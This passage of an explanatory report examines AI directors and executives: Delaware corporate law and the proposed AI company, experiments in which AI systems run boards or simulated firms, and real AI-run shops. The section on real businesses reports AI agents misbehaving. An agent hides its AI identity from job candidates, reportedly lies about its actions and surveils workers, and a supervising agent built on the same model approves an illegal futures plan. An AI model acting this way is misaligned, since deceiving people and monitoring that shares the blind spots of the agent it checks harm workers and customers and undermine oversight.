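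If legislators did allow AI directors, Delaware's existing rules on unequal votes would let a company give one less than a full vote. This would be a crude control, because its effect would depend on the number of human directors. On a board of ten people and an AI, half a vote would break a five-five tie just as a full vote would. On a board of nine people and an AI, a full vote could block a proposal that the people had backed by five to four, because five votes out of ten is not a majority. Half a vote could never change the result, because five votes out of nine and a half is a majority.

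Heminway is not persuaded to recommend an AI colleague to any board, and thinks many questions remain open. But directors already use public AI tools that nobody customised for board work, and Heminway asks how different that is from what Li has in mind, which is an awkward question for opponents. The legal difference is large, since a human director still casts the vote and answers for it. In practice, though, the tool could strongly influence that vote.

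In *The Independence Illusion*, a law student's defence of Li, Resnick (2026) criticises human directors. The directors of Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, approved a $300 million purchase of Tidal, a struggling music service owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. The court called it a terrible business decision but dismissed the shareholders' case, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director in Delaware. Resnick argues that an AI has no friends to protect, and that engineers can correct an AI's biases but not a friendship.

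The Block case is a fair criticism of human boards, but independence differs from accountability, and an AI that management chose and configured might have neither. Resnick compares AI with Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and argues that Congress responded to the scandal by bringing auditors within the liability system. But auditors are firms with money, licences and clients to lose. The comparison therefore supports making an AI's supplier or sponsor liable more than it supports relying on the AI itself.

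An AI's sponsor could be its supplier or the shareholder who nominated it. The sponsor would accept a director's duties for the AI's votes and hold capital or insurance to pay claims. There is some precedent in Delaware, which already lets companies take out a bond against dishonesty by their officers and agents. Legislators would need to allow non-human directors that have a named sponsor, set a minimum level of cover, and extend disqualification to sponsors that chose or supervised an AI badly.

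Insurers would then have a reason to study an AI's record before covering it, and the board could treat a high premium as a warning. But insurers are used to risks that are mostly independent. If two hundred companies had AI directors built on the same model, one flaw could produce two hundred claims in the same month. A sponsor with full insurance would also have less reason to be careful, so the law would probably have to make it bear part of any loss.

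Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson made a related proposal, without AI in mind, in *Boards-R-Us* (2014), a *Stanford Law Review* article on which Li builds. They suggested that companies hire a firm, called a board service provider, to act as their board, much as they hire an auditor. The firm could use AI to prepare or even determine its votes, and shareholders could sue it if it did the job carelessly.

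Using a board service provider requires less new law than Li's plan. Delaware would have to let legal entities serve as directors, but it would not have to decide whether an AI can owe duties. UK companies can already appoint a firm to every board seat but one. However, a board service provider could be a shell company with little money, so a reform would need a capital requirement so that the provider could pay damages if it lost a lawsuit.

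### Companies under software control

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that no reform may be necessary. Bayern's route uses a limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of business whose owners (called members) can arrange its management largely as they like. It works as follows:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rules, under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
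3. The person leaves the company without naming a successor.
4. The LLC still exists and can own property and sign contracts, but only the software now decides what it does.

The software never becomes a legal person. It controls one, which for many purposes is just as good.

The third step is the weakest, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule, or that two LLCs could own each other so that neither lacks a member. Critics reply that legislators never intended either result and that a court would not allow it. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay similarly claimed that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall in *Delaware proposes testing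 the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*.

"Not clearly prevented" is a weak legal basis for a business of any size, because banks and customers would not know whether the company validly existed. Bayern's argument shows that the law may have left a gap, but it does not answer the accountability objection, because nobody in the company it describes is answerable. Nor would it help an AI join a corporation's board, because corporations, unlike LLCs, are subject to the rule that directors must be natural persons. Legislators could permit Bayern's company without changing the law, but would have to legislate to be sure of preventing it.

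### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is considering letting an AI manage a company that has a responsible owner. A draft bill from June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, managed by an AI agent and owned by exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware entity. The company would dissolve if it had no member, and one AIC could not own another, so neither of Bayern's routes would work.

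The draft treats the AI's state of mind much as Ayres and Balkin suggest. It presumes that the AI knows any fact it holds or can derive, and intends the consequences a prudent person would foresee. The AI owes no fiduciary duties, but the member owes the company care and loyalty, must keep it adequately funded, and must run it personally if the AI stops doing so, until a replacement is in place.

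How much the member could lose is less clear. Suppose an AIC has assets of $3 million and debts of $1 million, the state has set its minimum capital at $1 million, and the agent's actions then lead to a $5 million judgment. One section of the draft shields the member because the company was adequately funded when the agent acted. Another requires the member to keep assets above total debts plus the minimum, which would now be $7 million, and lets creditors enforce this. If both sections are read literally, the member would have to pay in more than $4 million, so the shield would protect very little. A court might well read them differently, but legislators would do better to settle the point before anyone relies on it.

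Members would lose the shield if they used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The AIC would exist only within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules. The programme would last 30 months, and each participant would have to finish its test within 24. Participants could test only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. This seems to exclude shops that serve the public, although Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, introduces the plan with the example of an AI-run store in San Francisco.

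The Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) described the planned sandbox as a test of AI agents and their application to corporate governance. The draft is narrower than that. It would still require corporate directors to be natural persons, so no AI could join the board of a Fortune 500 company. Such a company could, however, own an AIC as a subsidiary and let an AI run it, with the parent's human directors responsible for supervision. This would let a large company try an AI chief executive at far less risk than handing over the whole business.

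The proposal's future is uncertain. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced it in the state legislature, where it would need three-fifths of each house. In October the chair of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). There is also an unresolved conflict of interest. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who argued publicly for the AIC with Nay, is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework.

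Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a trial would keep AI-run businesses "in daylight", where courts can reach them, and that a ban would push them offshore. The draft requires the agent to record every action, which could produce better evidence about AI management than any company has published so far. But it exempts the records that participants submit to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public would depend on the committee's final report, due within six months of the last test, to learn how the AI managers had performed.

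## How well do AI systems make board and executive decisions in experiments?

In experiments, AI systems have discussed a business case more thoroughly than groups of executives, and have been better than managers and investors at predicting which new products would raise the most money. When running simulated companies, some models beat business students, while others went bankrupt or neglected a new technology that their company needed. None of these experiments compared an AI with the experienced board of a major company on a real decision.

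### Boards working on the same case

In 2025 researchers at INSEAD, a French business school, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. INSEAD's summary of the study, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, describes the AI board as agents that followed normal board procedure and kept track of the discussion in a structured memory.

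Each board met for two hours. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, practicality of the decisions, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of discussion, and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them, according to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), a column in the magazine of the UK's Institute of Directors. The assessors complained that the human board members "hesitated and circled around options", made little use of the papers and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board cited figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and attached next steps to its decisions. It was weaker on the informal and personal side of the meeting.

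The result from one AI board is very little evidence. An AI board no better than the human boards would still have come first out of seven by luck one time in seven. The eight criteria are not eight separate tests, because the same assessors judged the same meeting on all of them, and a board that keeps to the point will probably get good marks for its chair too. INSEAD's summary gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how far ahead the AI board was. The researchers could have rerun the AI board cheaply, and fifty meetings on ten different cases would have shown how often it makes a bad decision.

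The result also depends on the choice of case. An AI reads every page of the board papers, which gives it a large advantage when they contain most of what the board needs. That advantage would be smaller if the main question were whether to trust the chief executive. It is fair to count the executives' poor preparation in the result, since real directors are short of time too, but people in an exercise may prepare less than directors who could be sued.

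The assessors may also have rewarded fluent prose. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On one difficult case, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet they got higher marks for the quality of their write-ups. The INSEAD and Wharton study could not have detected this kind of mistake, because it had no later outcome to check the boards' decisions against. Using AI assessors does not solve the problem, since they may share the AI board's idea of a good meeting. A better design would have someone rewrite all seven discussions in the same plain style before anyone rated them.

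### AI in a real company's meetings

Christian Stadler of Warwick Business School and Martin Reeves of BCG used AI in a real company, so the setting was realistic but they had no comparison group. From October 2023 they joined executive team meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of about $85 million. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, Giesswein was making several large decisions at the time. It was closing its Austrian factories and outsourcing all production, selling a sewing factory in Slovakia, and entering the US market.

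The researchers tried three ways of using AI, each in at least two versions. In the simplest, they gave ChatGPT the meeting's agenda, asked it which questions the team should discuss, and showed the team its suggestions as each item came up. When outsourcing was on the agenda, they also asked ChatGPT for arguments for and against it, and for what a company already making some of its shoes in China should consider. After each trial, they interviewed the two brothers who run the firm.

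Stadler and Reeves conclude in *When AI Gets a Board Seat* that AI was a valuable team member because it differed from the people. Hayadan's news report on the study, *What happened when artificial intelligence was added to board meetings?*, adds that the AI slowed the discussion, could lead to smarter decisions and made the managers trust it more.

Slower discussion may well be an improvement when a company is about to close its factories. But the evidence that the decisions were better is weak, because it rests largely on the two brothers' impressions of the trials, and nobody knows what Giesswein would have decided without ChatGPT. The managers' growing trust is not evidence of better decisions either, and it could be a problem if they began to check the AI's suggestions less before knowing how often those suggestions were right. The AI had no vote, so the study is about how an AI adviser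 affects a meeting, not how well an AI decides.

### Running a simulated company

A simulation lets researchers put an AI in charge of a company and see what its decisions lead to. In an early example, from February to July 2024, 344 people and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played a game in which they ran a car company. The human players included students and senior executives of a South Asian bank, according to Entrepreneur. Players had to maximise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board for as long as possible.

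Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o beat the human players on market share and profitability in a game built on real data about car prices, sales and economic trends. However, it coped badly with shocks such as the COVID-19 slump, and the game's virtual board fired it sooner than the student players, as heise online's *AI as boss* recounts.

These two results are compatible, because a chief executive can do well in most years and still fail. Suppose an AI earns 20% more each year than a human chief executive but lasts four years instead of eight. In total, the AI earns what the human would earn in 4.8 years, so the human earns more over all eight. A board that looked only at the AI's four years would see nothing wrong.

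The Cambridge study tested only one model, which is now more than two years old. One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, founded the company that designed the game, so he had a commercial interest in the attention it received.

#### Back Bay Battery

Allen and McDonald tested many more models on a game called Back Bay Battery, which business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two. Sales of the old battery fall around the fourth year. Sales of the new one can grow quickly, but only after several years of steady investment. Players usually do best by protecting the old business while making modest early investments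 in the new one. A player who badly misses the sales forecasts, or loses money three years in a row, gets fired.

Allen and McDonald tested 34 language models, 21 of them proprietary and 13 open. Each year a model received the information that a human player would see, and returned 14 numbers and an explanation. Guides to the game are public, so a model might have read how to win. To make the game harder to recognise, they rewrote the introduction and changed the distinctive names, so that the supercapacitor became the "Quantum Storage Cell". They checked the disguise on six models. Four could describe the game accurately when given its real name, but none gave relevant advice when given its new name.

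The human baseline was 249 MBA students on their first attempt. Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the average student. By early 2025 several models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did better, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from later in 2025, scored below the student average. GPT-5, for instance, made good profits from the old battery but invested little in the new one. In one explanation it recommended pausing research on the supercapacitor "due to long lead times", although the long lead time was the reason to start early.

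Before concluding that newer models are worse at strategy, one should look at how the researchers calculated the scores. The overall score is

(*P* + *R* + *E*) / 3,

where *P* is total profit, *R* is total revenue (leaving out the new battery's sales in the final year) and *E* is those final-year sales. Each is rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. Take an invented run with the highest profit of all (*P* = 1), low revenue (*R* = 0.2) and no sales of the new battery (*E* = 0). It scores 0.4, while a run with 0.6 on everything scores 0.6. If profit counted for 80% of the score and the other two for 10% each, the first run would win by 0.82 to 0.6.

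The standard instructions did not specify which of the three to pursue, so a model that pursued profit had not obviously made a mistake. Allen and McDonald tested whether this explained the decline by telling the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the best earlier models had done without the hint, so the unclear goal does not explain the whole decline. But o3-mini, the best model under the original instructions, now overspent on the new battery and was fired much earlier. In a version of the game without firing, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini fell in the ranking. A model's rank therefore depends heavily on the wording of the task and the rules of the game.

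The comparison with students is imperfect too, as the researchers acknowledge. The students were not experienced managers, and they played at home without supervision. They were also taking a course that covered disruptive innovation, so they probably expected the new technology to matter. The game itself is also a problem because it assumes that successful companies fail by neglecting new technologies, the theory that made one of its designers, Clayton Christensen, famous. Real companies also lose fortunes on new technologies that never take off, and a director who remembered those cases might do badly at Back Bay Battery.

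#### Five hundred days in charge

Two more demanding tests from 2026 require the AI to find its own information and act on it. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent can search the company's databases, write its own forecasting programs and use 34 tools, for example to set prices or negotiate with large customers. It has to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

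In the best of each model's three runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million. Many of the other models went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 at first attracted more customers than Claude Fable 5, but lost them all midway through. No model did as well as a simple program that followed fixed rules.

In Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, eight companies compete in the same market, again for 500 days, each starting with $500,000 in cash. The agents set new policies every week. The main experiment produced 24 results for each model, and the average gain or loss shows how much the models differ:

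| Who ran the company | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 37.5% |

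GPT-5.6 Sol lost to a fixed rule in the Princeton test by Chen and colleagues but beat one in the test by Yan and colleagues, so a claim that a model is "better than a simple rule" means little unless the reader knows the rule and the market. Yan and colleagues chose their rule by searching through 75 simulated markets, and the models got no such practice. But those markets had nine companies and the test had eight, so the rule may not have been the best one for the test.

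Yan and colleagues also measured how each model affected its competitors. They ran the market with the model in charge of one company, then again with the fixed rule in its place, and compared the results. With GPT-6 Astra in charge, the company did $116,000 better than under the rule, and its seven rivals did $350,000 better in total. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the company did $132,000 better, but its rivals did $221,000 worse in total. These are averages over only three sets of market conditions, and in one of Sol's three, the combined change for all eight companies was positive.

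Shareholders would not usually mind if their chief executive took business from rivals, but a regulator might if many companies in one industry put the same model in charge. A test of a single company would not reveal this issue.

Neither of these tests had human players, so they can't show whether an experienced executive would have done better than the models or the rule. They can show that one model manages better than another, or that most models do worse than the rule.

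### Predicting which ventures succeed

Past business decisions are a poor test of a language model's judgement, because the model may have read how they turned out. A model that "predicts" that a famous merger will fail may be remembering the failure. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking models about events that were still under way.

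They took 30 technology projects that were raising money from the public on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The models, and the people they competed with, had to predict which projects would raise the most. They all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Everyone made their predictions over three days, starting on 31 October 2025, and the researchers lodged them in a public archive before the results were known. A model can memorise only what exists when its training ends, and at that point neither the campaigns nor their results existed. (Three campaigns reached their deadlines during the three days, but the summaries contained no results.)

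Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. The researchers turned these into a ranking and compared it with the actual one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Who made the predictions | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
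| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper's introduction gives the best investor's accuracy as roughly 60%, and NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* gives it as three in five. The figure in the detailed results is 67%, so both summaries make the gap look wider than it was.

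With only 30 projects, luck could play a large part. The difference between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001), but the difference between Gemini and the best investor just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the investor was the best of three people, and the best of a larger group tends to have had more luck. That extra luck cannot explain the whole difference, though, because the average correlation across all 19 models was 0.51, which is higher than the best investor's.

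The managers had a harder task than it appears because each of the 346 made only three comparisons rather than considering every project. Their combined ranking therefore contained little more than one judgement per comparison, with different managers making different comparisons.

The managers did much better on a different measure. If each evaluator had backed their five favourite projects, the managers' choices would have included 85% of the money raised by the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's total, so the measure mostly depends on whether an evaluator picked those two. A venture capital fund can similarly be wrong about most companies and still make money if it finds the rare big winner.

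The researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, with models only, and found a broadly similar pattern with somewhat lower accuracy. The study is the strongest evidence so far that an AI can judge business prospects better than people, because real customers decided the results. But it covers only small consumer products over a few weeks. As Csaszar and colleagues note, the success of an acquisition also depends on how well the buyer integrates the company. A board therefore has to predict its own managers' performance, and a 500-word summary would help little with that.

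### Choosing between conflicting advisers

A chief executive often gets sensible but incompatible advice from different colleagues. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such advice, using a different benchmark from the Princeton one but with the same name, CEO-Bench. The model plays a chief executive who decides how much money to move between a company's business units. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing each recommend something different, based on information the others lack.

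The benchmark has 13 scenarios. A computer program scores each plan on whether it balances the advice, is bold enough for the company's situation, takes account of earlier decisions, and obeys fixed limits such as a cap on the amount moved. Five models took the test once each, and their overall scores ranged from 63.87 for Nvidia's Nemotron-9B to 73.86 for Google's Gemma-4-27B.

The models were much better at producing valid plans than well-judged ones. Validity scores ranged from 79 to 93, and boldness scores from 58 to 70. Only 5 of the 65 plans broke a fixed limit, but the program marked 21 as too timid. Dai and colleagues suggest that caution may be a general result of training models to follow instructions. They also describe a trade-off in which models that engage more with conflicting views act less decisively. The averages do not show this trade-off, since the two models that balanced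 the advice best also scored highest for boldness. It could still exist within individual scenarios.

One scenario shows how debatable the scoring is. A company has 8.2 months of cash left, high debts, and a unit in a fast-growing market. The finance head warns that moving a lot of money could prompt a review by lenders. The marketing head wants to move 20–25% of the company's resources, but the technology head says the growing unit cannot absorb more than 6 percentage points without new infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% and scored 54 because it followed the marketing head and ignored the other two. Qwen-Plus moved 7%, which the researchers considered too cautious, and scored 68. Gemma moved 14%, more than twice the technology head's limit, and scored 82. An experienced finance director might well prefer Qwen's plan.

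Qwen-Plus and Nemotron-9B, which were among the weaker models overall, scored highest in three especially difficult scenarios. In one of them, a unit that the company had been expanding suddenly lost 35% of its potential market. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of resources away from it and scored 88, while Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 3% and scored 35. Perhaps a simple approach works well when the signal is strong, but three scenarios with one attempt each are too few to tell.

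The models were also small or old by the standards of June 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best systems would perform. There were no human participants, so it is unclear whether a score of 74 is better or worse than a typical chief executive's. The setting also involved less conflict than it might seem, because a single model worked through the advisers' views and the final decision in one go. Real colleagues can argue back, exaggerate their case or threaten to resign.

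### How far can a simulation be trusted?

The most important limitation of all these simulations, however good the scoring, is that someone has already defined the problem. In Back Bay Battery, the player knows that there are two technologies and a research budget to divide between them. In a real company, an executive might first have to notice that a new technology exists, and then persuade colleagues that it is a threat. The BCG Henderson Institute similarly argues that, unlike participants in laboratory studies in general, real executives face problems that keep changing and that nobody has framed for them, often with incomplete or wrong data.

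Simulated customers and suppliers are another problem. If a language model plays a supplier, the AI in charge may win a discount with a promise that no real supplier would believe. Chen and colleagues avoided this by making their customers follow mathematical rules, but such a simulation leaves out anything the rules don't cover, such as an employee leaking a document or a minister complaining about a factory closure. An AI could do very well in it and still be unprepared for the events that most often get chief executives fired.

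Simulations can also make AI look worse than it is. Yan and colleagues limited each agent to 32 replies and 60 minutes per decision, and their results partly reflect how reliably each model used the tools. A large company would give an AI chief executive more computing power and better software. It would also let the AI consult the people who know the business, which none of the 500-day agents could do.

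### Analysis, prediction and choice

The experiments measure different parts of an executive's judgement. Analysis means working out what the available information implies, including the options and risks. Prediction means saying what will happen, so that someone can check it later. Choice under conflict means committing the company to a course of action when its aims conflict or its people disagree, and no option satisfies them all.

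| Study | What the AI did | Human comparison | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* | Discussed one case as a board | Six boards of executives | Analysis |
| Stadler and Reeves | Suggested questions and arguments to a real team | None | Usefulness of its analysis, as the managers saw it |
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Ran a car company | 344 players | Choice between growth and survival |
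| Allen and McDonald | Ran a battery company | 249 MBA students | Choice between present profit and future growth |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Ranked 30 new products | 346 managers and three investors | Prediction |
| Dai and colleagues | Moved money between business units | None | Choice between conflicting advisers |
| Chen and colleagues | Ran a software company | None | Analysis and choice over a long period |
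| Yan and colleagues | Ran a company against seven rivals | None | Analysis and choice under competition |

Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at predicting which ventures would succeed, with GPT-5 close behind. Yet both scored below the average MBA student at Back Bay Battery, a game in which the player had to give up some profit now for later growth. The tasks differ in other ways too, so these results do not prove that the models predict well but choose badly. But a board would be wrong to assume that an AI that predicts accurately can also decide what the company should give up.

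An AI adviser mainly needs to analyse and predict, and the evidence is more favourable for these tasks. An AI director would also have to choose between conflicting aims, and an AI chief executive would have to do so every day. The only study to test conflicting advice directly used small or old models and did not compare them with people.

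## What has happened when an AI ran a real business?

Since 2025, AI agents have run several small businesses with real customers and money. A group of office vending machines became profitable after a poor start. A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm have lost money, and the results from three small software businesses are mixed and hard to check. People did part of the work in every case and often corrected the agent's mistakes.

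### Project Vend's first phase

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an AI run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

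Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius lost money in this first phase. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When staff started ordering cubes of tungsten metal, Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

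The discounts are the most worrying of these mistakes for anyone considering an AI chief executive, because Claudius analysed the problem correctly but still didn't change its behaviour. Memory may have been part of the cause, since the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once and Claudius relied on notes. Anthropic also blamed the model's training as a helpful assistant for making it too willing to grant requests. The company expected better tools and instructions to fix many of the failures.

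### An AI chief executive for the vending business

The second phase, later in 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

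Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and had to approve financial decisions. Claudius reported to it in a separate Slack channel. In one message, Cash praised the day's revenue of $408.75 and told Claudius to "Build the empire." The same message gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

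According to Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved after Cash arrived. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund can cost far more than a discount. One full refund on a $20 item loses the $20 saved by cancelling ten 10% discounts on items at that price.

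Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether it's true, because the models, tools and instructions changed during the same period and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic also gives the number of refunds without the number per sale, so some of the increase in refunds may be due to higher sales.

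Making Claudius follow a procedure was more effective. It had to look up the price and delivery date before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both were realistic. Giving the custom T-shirts and hats to a separate agent also worked better than adding a supervisor, perhaps because the agents' jobs were clearly separate.

#### Why a similar model is a poor check

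Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed a contract for 400 pounds of onions, with the two sides paying each other the difference if the market price moved. This was an onion futures contract, which a 1958 US law bans. Neither agent noticed, and Cash dropped the plan only after another staff member told them about the law.

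A supervisor that shares a shopkeeper's blind spots can miss many more bad proposals than an independent one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the shopkeeper makes 100 bad proposals. An independent supervisor that catches 80% of them lets 20 through. If the supervisor instead has the same blind spot as the shopkeeper on 60 of the proposals, it catches none of those and 80% of the other 40, so 68 get through. The company's records would show two approvals for each of the 68, which might make the board overconfident.

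Giving the two agents different instructions did not solve the problem. Cash was supposed to be strict, but the two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts. A board that wanted an AI to monitor its AI chief executive would do better to choose a model from a different company, though the benefit depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. It would also need checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as a spending limit or a compulsory legal review.

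#### How good the vending business became

Anthropic's employees were unusual customers, since many of them were trying to make the agent misbehave. The Wall Street Journal reporters who later took over a vending machine were unusual too, and they talked the agent into giving away all its stock. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, despite regular help from its team. It also describes weak long-term planning and a habit of putting customers' happiness before profit.

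By June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive. He told Fortune that the original vending business was doing so well that humans probably couldn't do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Nobody has published a comparison with a human shopkeeper, and Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the claim because it has since begun offering Pion, a platform for handing a business over to agents. The claim is still believable for a vending machine, where the decisions are simple and an agent can repeat them many times.

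### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna ran on models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) and Google. It handled hiring, stock, prices, suppliers and marketing, and chose two full-time employees after phone interviews. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

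Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* puts early revenue at about $2,000. By September the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. A visiting SFGATE reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

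The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months' rent would be $37,500. The remaining $2,500 could not have covered two full-time wages, stock and tokens, and sales were too low to make up the difference. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the costs from other funds. However, the store lead told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026) that the staff were not pushing sales, and new shops with human managers often lose money too.

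But Luna's choice of stock looks like a serious problem. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes early visitors finding an empty window, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Five months later the SFGATE reporter still found little worth buying. A chief executive's main job is strategy, and Andon Labs' other co-founder, Axel Backlund, said that Luna might lack something more strategic, although it could buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff.

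#### Hiring and firing

Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that knowing would make them less likely to take the job, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. A human manager might be tempted to do the same, but would usually conceal something from one candidate at a time, whereas an AI that ran recruitment for a large company could mislead thousands before anyone noticed.

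Other reported mistakes include scheduling errors, large unnecessary orders and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store and surveilled employees. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so it is weaker evidence than Andon Labs' own account of the hiring.

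In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and that people at Andon Labs then reviewed and carried out the dismissal. The decision seems reasonable, but a good manager would probably have acted sooner, and an employer that applies its rules only when somebody remembers them may find a dismissal hard to defend.

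#### Who was running the shop?

Accounts of Luna's authority differ. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when its tools break or the strategy is uncertain. The SFGATE reporter had the impression that people had to approve every decision. A shop assistant told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

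All three could be partly right. Luna might order the soap without asking anyone and still depend on people for everything that happens on the shop floor. The assistant sometimes ignored an instruction to check the back room because he did not want to leave customers unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. A complete log of Luna's decisions, with every human approval and correction marked, would make it easier to judge how much real authority it had.

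### The café in Stockholm

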